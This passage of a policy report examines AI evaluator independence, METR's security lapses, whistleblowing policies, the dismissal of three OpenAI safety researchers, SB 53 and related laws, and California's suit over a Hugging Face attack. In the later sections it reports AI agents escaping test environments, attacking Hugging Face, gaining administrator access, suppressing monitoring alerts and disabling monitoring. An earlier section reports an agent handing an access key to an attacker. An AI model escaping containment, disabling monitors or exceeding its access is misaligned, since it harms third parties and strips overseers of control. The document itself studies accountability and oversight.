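Developers often cite the risk of leaks as a reason to limit evaluators' access, so evaluators also need to show that they can keep secrets. In February 2026, METR wrote that only the researchers involved in evaluating a non-public model could see its outputs. Three months later, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made some sensitive outputs accessible. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen private data.

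In March, an attacker stole the access key from a researcher's personal server. The researcher had put the key there and protected it with an AI-written app, which silently stopped checking who was logging in. The attacker got the key by asking an AI agent on the server for it.

METR's practice in May did not match what it had said in February, which is the same kind of gap found at the developers. METR had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, but that covers only the design of security controls at one point in time. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over several months.

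METR hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones, and had an outside security firm check its findings on the theft. It published a detailed account of both incidents on 31 August, months after they happened. Several of the AI companies it works with saw the text first, and METR made minor wording changes after their comments. Consulting them was reasonable because the incidents involved access they had provided. METR disclosed the consultation, although readers can't see which words changed.

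### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding and business ties | Readers mistaking a commissioned test for a disinterested one | The incentive to please the company |
| Cooling-off periods for staff | An evaluator moving straight to a company she has just assessed | Shares she already owns, and hopes of a job later |
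| Pooled funding | A company rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract | The company's control over access |
| Published refusals of access | A company presenting a narrow review as a full one | The missing evidence, and the fear of not being invited back |

Disclosure takes little effort and would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath. It helps much less with Accenture, whose joint business with Anthropic was public from the start.

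Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate the cost at about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, close to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would remove Anthropic's control over Accenture's fee, but it would also need a rule against hiring firms that sell the product they assess. It would change little for METR, which already operates without the companies' money.

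Financial auditing has a cooling-off rule that AI evaluators could adopt. In the United States, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. A general ban on joining AI developers would make Barnes's hiring problem worse, since few researchers would want to rule out most of the jobs in their field. A one-year ban on joining a company they had recently assessed would hurt hiring much less and would cover the moves that matter most.

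### Facts a small safety organisation can publish

A small organisation may not be able to afford an outside audit of its own conduct, but it can publish most of these facts on a single page:

- What its work did not cover, and whether anyone had agreed to act on the results. METR did this in 2024 for its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude.
- Its main funders, the estimated value of any free credits, and the date of any change to its rules on donations. METR's free tokens show why a list of cash gifts is not enough.
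- Who commissioned each test, and who has seen the questions and answers. It should refuse contracts that forbid this, as Epoch came close to admitting after FrontierMath.
- Any other business with a company it assesses, and how much of its income comes from that business. Accenture's work with Anthropic is the obvious case.
- Who approved the staff on each assessment, which of them hold shares in AI developers, and where they go next. OpenAI's approval of Transluce's team and the departures from Epoch both bear on this.
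- The access it requested and the access it was refused, as Transluce has promised to report.
- Who read each report before publication, and what changed as a result. METR disclosed the first for its security post, but described the changes only as minor.
- Its own security lapses, with dates and the earlier statement that each one contradicts. METR's readers currently have to compare its posts from February and August themselves.

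## Staff who speak up and the credibility of individuals

Employees see a developer's work every day, whereas an embedded evaluator may spend six weeks there and see only what her contract allows. In the earlier fictional example, outsiders could read the company's promise to test the release version of each model, but only staff could know that engineers had trained one model for six more days after the test. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that secrecy and technical complexity leave many of AI's risks visible only to insiders.

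Few employees know both what their organisation has committed to and what it does in practice. An engineer may never have read the safety framework, and its author may not know what the engineers did last week. A reporting system therefore has to accept reports from people who have noticed something odd but can't yet show that it breaks a commitment.

### Why staff keep quiet

An employee who notices a gap between her company's commitments and its practice usually has a contract that forbids her to reveal company secrets, and she may not be able to describe the gap without revealing one. If she holds shares in the company, bad news could lower their value. American technology companies also normally reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, so a promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce unless a law backs it.

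As a further restraint, OpenAI once tied non-disparagement agreements for departing staff to equity they had already earned, but it has since removed those terms, according to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024. They said OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators, and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. Such agreements also mislead the public, who cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because she is content or because she fears losing her shares.

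The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, cites two SEC figures in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. These figures suggest that reporting internally first, as companies ask, carries some risk. However, the 95% is not the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation, and it is high partly because most people try internal channels first and an employer can hardly punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

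### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

Korbak and Balesni had campaigned to keep models' written reasoning readable, since it can reveal misbehaviour. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to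 help with the investigation.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

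OpenAI says its investigation found that the dismissed researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. The leaders said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

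Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says she heard that she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

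The two accounts agree on quite a lot. Korbak says he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI's written policy lists unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. So OpenAI may well be right that he broke a rule. But using the wrong app is much less serious than leaking a trade secret, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information anyone mishandled. The disappearing messages make it harder to establish whether there was a leak, since they could have contained proof either way.

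The choice of people doesn't show OpenAI's motive either, because an honest investigation and a pretextual one could both have led to the same three people. Anyone looking for a leak to a safety researcher would start with the employees who talked to safety researchers, and those were also the employees pressing the company on safety.

OpenAI's history has made many outsiders suspicious. In April 2024 it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. The resemblance is a good reason to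 ask OpenAI for evidence, but it can't show what happened in 2026.

No later finding has settled the dispute. By late October, Balesni seemed less sure of the motive. He wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, the attorney general's office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair policy, but the three researchers could agree to let an outside lawyer read the investigation file and publish a conclusion.

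#### The effect on other staff

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI was right to make them. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI rejected his description. His account is still plausible, because staff who don't know which conduct led to the dismissals can't be sure they will avoid it.

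In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called this a key early test. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but he pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The November agreement with Apollo Research contains a clear rule, which allows confidential discussions only with authorised staff. Those employees can be sure they are allowed to talk to the evaluators, but everyone else has a good reason to avoid them.

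### The parts of a reporting system

A company that wants staff to report problems has to decide who may report, what they may report and to whom, how it will protect them, who will investigate, and what it will tell them in response. OpenAI (2026) covers all of these in the policy it revised in January. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect the same month and sets its own rules.

| Part | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 |
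|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors and interns | Staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks |
| What | Misconduct, or any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |
| To whom | Managers, the compliance team, an anonymous line or public authorities | An anonymous internal channel or public authorities |
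| Protection | A ban on retaliation, with penalties up to dismissal | A ban on retaliation, and legal fees for employees who win in court |
| Investigation | A formal investigation for misconduct, but only a review for safety concerns | Quarterly summaries of reports and responses for officers and directors |
| Feedback | For misconduct, an acknowledgement within two working days and usually an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, notice that the review has ended | Monthly updates |

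OpenAI's distinction between misconduct and safety concerns matters a lot. Suppose an engineer had believed in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI lists non-compliance with the framework as a safety concern, so the compliance team would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The team could have answered yes without deciding what the framework required. An intentional breach would count as misconduct and could lead to a formal investigation, but an engineer can rarely know what her managers intended.

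SB 53 would help this engineer because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so she could report a broken commitment as a breach of the law. She would not need to show that the breach could cause a catastrophe, which *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes as a threat to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

However, the law defines covered staff narrowly. The engineers in the fictional example might fall outside the definition, since their job was to train the model, not to manage its risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's older whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. An engineer outside the covered group would therefore have the least protection if she reported a serious danger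 that broke no law.

Neither OpenAI's policy nor the older law clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator. OpenAI promises not to punish reports to outside authorities, but the authorities it lists are public bodies, and an evaluator such as METR is a private nonprofit. The older law protects reports to the government or to someone with authority over the employee. This is a serious omission because evaluators depend on candid conversations with staff.

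OpenAI's list of places to report misconduct includes Global Security Investigations, the team that questioned the three researchers about the leak. An employee who had broken a minor rule while uncovering a major problem might be reluctant to report it to that team first.

#### How the published policies compare

AIWI had criticised OpenAI's earlier three-page policy on raising concerns. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new thirteen-page version the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. It praised the new deadlines for feedback, though the policy applies them only to misconduct.

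AIWI also found that the policy did not mention several duties under SB 53, including the monthly updates and the quarterly summaries. OpenAI may carry out these duties anyway, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them. The policy also describes no way to appeal and gives no figures on how often people use the system or what happens to them afterwards.

Anthropic's narrower policy, published in December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time. Staff, and apparently outside research partners, can report anonymously. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. This exception is essential because the officer approves some of the decisions that staff might want to report. Covering these breaches also fills a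 gap in the law, since SB 53 would not necessarily treat a breach of the voluntary scaling policy as a violation.

Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI considered a first among frontier developers. The results would be more useful if Anthropic published them. The number of reports would not be enough on its own, because zero reports could mean nobody saw a breach or nobody trusted the channel. AIWI suggests also tracking how many reporters choose to stay anonymous, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process.

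Other developers have disclosed less about their whistleblowing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI reported that it had a policy but kept it private, and Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

### When to believe an individual

In disputes like the one at OpenAI, the public has to weigh one person's word against another's. Job titles don't help much, since a chief executive and a dismissed researcher may both know a great deal and have reasons to mislead.

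Specific statements are easier to judge because they can turn out to be wrong. In their October letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI might use their dismissals to end its work with METR or sharply limit what auditors could see. The first did not happen, since OpenAI chose METR as one of its evaluators in November. The second fear was more accurate, though there is no evidence that the dismissals caused the limits on access. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" was also specific enough for outsiders to check.

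Balesni's statement that AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans is much harder to test. It shows how worried he is, but no event short of the catastrophe would show whether the number was too high or too low. He could make the statement more useful by naming results from the next year that would raise or lower his estimate.

People should also declare what they stand to gain. The researchers want to clear their names, and OpenAI needs to reassure regulators and investors. A statement that serves the speaker's interest can still be true, but one that goes against it deserves more weight. While still at OpenAI, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and "very happy" that it allowed him to say so. Both remarks make him a more believable witness, because the criticism could have harmed his career and the praise now weakens any claim that OpenAI never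 tolerated dissent.

A record of precise corrections also adds to a person's credibility. When Greenblatt warned about his AI agents' errors, readers learned which parts of the Hugging Face analysis to treat carefully. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's story about Astra "confused". He may have been right, but readers can't tell from that word alone which claim to discard.

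### What a resignation can prove

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying.

Giving up his shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, for the same reason that schooling works as a signal in Spence's model. Someone who privately thought the danger was small would leave only if he valued the publicity more than the shares, while someone who believed his industry might kill everyone would have a further reason to go. The signal is weaker if he expects a well-paid job or a profitable public career elsewhere, so it helps to know what he did next as well as what he gave up.

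The sacrifice is much weaker evidence that he is right, because people can give up just as much for a mistaken belief as for a true one. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. If the danger is real, 200 of them come to believe in it; if it isn't, 150 still do, because the arguments persuade some people either way. Each believer has a 1% chance of resigning. The chance that at least one person resigns is then 87% if the danger is real and 78% if it isn't. Someone who initially thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should raise that only to about 53% on hearing of a resignation. These numbers are invented, but in a large enough workforce someone will probably quit in protest whether or not the danger is real.

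Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so each signature is weaker evidence of conviction. But if Wang's guess is roughly right, the petition is better evidence of how common the worry is than one resignation.

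A resignation is better evidence of danger when the person reveals something others didn't know. Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him. That report concerned OpenAI's agents and was public, so readers can study it and decide whether they agree with him. If he had described a specific safeguard that Anthropic had promised but not built, investigators would have had something to check.

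Resigning also deprives the public of an observer inside the company. Korbak could argue within OpenAI for giving METR more access until he left in October, so when OpenAI announced its terms for evaluators in November, he could only criticise them from outside.

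## Laws that make safety statements enforceable

Employees and evaluators can reveal broken safety promises, but they can't force a company to keep them. A government can enforce a promise once a law makes it a duty. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, does this by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

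SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

The fictional developer promised to test the release version of every new model for dangerous biological abilities, then trained one model for six more days after its test. If it is a large developer, SB 53 first requires it to publish a framework that covers a list of topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer could cover the topic of outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

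The company must then comply with what it published. Releasing the retrained model would therefore break the law, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The Midas Project relied on this duty when it accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The developer can drop the promise later, but when it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. According to Zhu, xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty in June 2026 and published no account of the change. If xAI counted as a large developer, as the revenue of its corporate group suggests, that omission is hard to reconcile with SB 53.

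SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the fictional developer's system card stated that its tests covered the release version. The person who wrote this may have believed it, since nobody had told her about the extra training, but a court could still find it unreasonable to publish the claim without checking which version the testers had used. A company that keeps a register of its commitments, with an owner and evidence for each, would be much better able to defend itself.

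SB 53 doesn't require an audit, which would be the natural last step. An earlier draft would have made large developers hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, so in practice someone has to notice the six days of training and persuade the attorney general's office to act.

### California, New York and the European Union

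New York's RAISE Act started as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties.

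| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, on a similar definition | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 calculations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where these help to reduce risk |
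| Who verifies | No required auditor; the attorney general can sue | An office in the state's financial regulator, with lawsuits by the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office, plus outside evaluators in many cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
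| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. The fines in the table are for breaking the Act, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

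The largest difference is in who reads the documents. In California, the public can read a developer's framework, but no official has to judge its quality. Under the Code, developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, whose staff can ask for more evidence and object to weak safeguards, but the public may see only a summary. The European arrangement makes it easier to catch a bad framework, provided the AI Office has enough experts, while California's lets watchdogs such as The Midas Project check developers against their published frameworks.

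The Code is also closer than SB 53 to Zhu's recommendation for revisions. It calls for developers to record how and why they changed a framework, while SB 53 calls only for a justification.

### Fines and revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large under the law. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be $600 million.

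Suppose breaking a promise lets a company launch a week early and earn an extra $10 million in profit. If it were sure to be fined $1 million, it would still be $9 million better off. With a 2% chance of a $600 million fine, the expected fine would be $12 million, more than the company would gain by launching early. The $600 million figure overstates the likely fine under the European law, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. The $1 million figure may understate the fine under SB 53, which sets its limit per violation. A company that used a model without the promised safeguards for three months might have committed one violation or many, and the penalty clause doesn't specify how to count them.

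Beyond the fine, a finding that a developer broke the law would worry customers and investors, and could help people suing it for other reasons. But SB 53's penalties alone would do little to deter a company that cares mainly about money.

### Making audits part of the law

Two California bills from 2025 addressed the lack of auditors. In an early version of SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed having the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The proposal was close to Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers, and had the same weakness if developers could choose the most lenient certifier.

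The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors doing work required by state law to enrol with a state agency, and would let members of the public report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to find out that an auditor had a bad record, but AB 1405 left it to other laws to require audits.

Combining the two ideas would be more useful than either alone. A state could require the audit, keep the list of approved auditors, and assign an auditor from it. That last step would follow the reform in Gujarat, where assigned auditors reported pollution much more honestly.

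### California's suit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of the month, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. The state sued on 16 November, and no court has yet ruled on its allegations.

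The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The cover does not cite SB 53.

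| Allegation | Evidence the state cites | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public by describing robust monitoring and secure test environments | Agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days; OpenAI says it learned of this from Hugging Face days later | The wording and date of each assurance, and the monitoring in place at the time |
| OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing although its safeguards were too weak | In the preceding weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment | The alerts, and a list of who saw them |
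| The attack was part of a pattern | OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | A dated list of the incidents, with the severity of each |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | It answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages | The questions and OpenAI's full replies |

The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

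The figure of 80 may overstate how serious the incidents were. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that strayed onto one website and a swarm that broke into a server could both count as a loss of control. But some incidents were clearly serious. The complaint describes agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and others that reached foreign government databases holding health information.

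The state's complaint that OpenAI removes safeguards during experiments is weaker than it looks, because testers often need a model without its usual refusals to find out what it can do. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. It matters more whether OpenAI contained and monitored those models as carefully as it claimed, and here the state can use OpenAI's later disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

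OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Those admissions may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than anyone else's. They are a weak defence against the claim about misleading statements, because the truth of OpenAI's assurances doesn't depend on what happened at other labs.

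#### Why the older laws may suit the state better

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with frameworks. The Unfair Competition Law covers what a business tells the public about almost anything, and the state has to show only that people were likely to be misled, not that the company meant to deceive them.

SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would more plausibly qualify under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Even then, the deception would have to reveal a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

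The penalties are harder to compare because the total depends on how courts count violations. California wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves, IBTimes UK reports. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would give a maximum of $400,000, but courts can count misleading communications instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for the misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could matter more to the company than the penalties.

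The suit could discourage companies from being candid. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and its years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks now help the state argue that it knew the danger. The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. The best protection is mandatory reporting, with lower penalties for companies that come forward early. SB 53 has the beginnings of such a duty, but its definition of a reportable incident would need to cover serious break-ins that hurt nobody.

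OpenAI already faced suits from at least eight other states over harm they say its chatbots caused. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Those cases mostly concern what ChatGPT told its users. California's suit is more relevant to safety frameworks because the state is asking a court to judge what happened during research that the public never saw.

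### What federal authorities have done

At the end of September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, which it has long used against companies that break their published promises, especially on privacy.

The FTC's case against Facebook illustrates how this works. The FTC accused the company of breaking privacy promises, and in 2012 finalised an order that required outside assessments every two years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for doing so. But the required assessments could overlook problems. PricewaterhouseCoopers judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period in which the company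 knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, it was described as a "statement of principles" under which companies would maintain "robust internal controls". Companies are also asked to have an external auditor or evaluator and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

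If a signatory never hires an auditor, nobody can sue it for breaking the accord. It could still violate consumer protection law if it falsely told customers that it had robust internal controls, since that law applies to voluntary statements as well. A court would have to decide whether "robust" had a definite meaning, and the company could argue that customers should have treated the word as ordinary boasting.

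Many state officials want more than this. In September, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and in 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but his administration can challenge one in court.

### The free speech challenge

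A private lawsuit may be a greater threat to the state laws. In December 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued California over AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law unlawfully compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. A judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on compelled speech could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

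Much depends on how strictly the appeals court examines the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. The lower court applied an intermediate test and looked for a valid state interest in the information. California wants a lenient test, arguing that buyers need accurate information to choose between products. Even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to challenge such laws and might delay them.

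Some parts of SB 53 look less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than others. Requiring a company to follow its framework regulates what it does, and the US Constitution gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. The duty to publish a framework is the most vulnerable. If a court struck it down, a company could withdraw its framework, and the duty to follow it would no longer apply.

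### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Under SB 53, a developer that promises to test every release version can face a penalty for missing one, while a developer that says it "may consider" testing can skip every test without breaking its framework. The second developer is more dangerous but faces less legal risk. Sensible lawyers will therefore try to replace "will" with "may", so state enforcement could weaken companies' frameworks.

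Some evidence suggests that companies respond in this way. Anthropic put its more demanding promises in a voluntary policy and wrote a thinner compliance framework for the law. xAI dropped a numerical limit that outsiders could check and now relies on its own judgement of each risk. Both changes went in the direction critics would predict, but neither proves that SB 53 was the cause. xAI had already been embarrassed over its limit, and Anthropic gave other reasons for rewriting its voluntary policy.

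Defenders of SB 53 can answer that detailed standards would soon go out of date. Anthropic's automated tests of research ability stopped being useful once its models reached the top of the scale, so a law that required those tests in 2024 would now make developers run them for no benefit. Even SB 53's definition of a frontier model may become outdated, because it counts the calculations used in training, and developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it. The law does require a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

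This is a good argument against writing particular tests and thresholds into a statute, but a much weaker one for leaving everything to the companies. The EU Code requires developers to assess four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and lets them propose their own thresholds. The AI Office can reject a weak proposal, so a company gains less by promising little. Public nuisance law also reduces this advantage because it applies to the harm a company causes whether or not the company promised to prevent it.

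Legislators could also write into law the parts of a commitment that don't depend on the science. They could require every developer to name the person who approves a release, set a deadline for publishing results, and keep proof that customers receive the same weights that were tested. Such a law would have covered the fictional developer's six days of extra training regardless of which biological test experts preferred that year, and the company could not have avoided it by writing "may" in its commitment.
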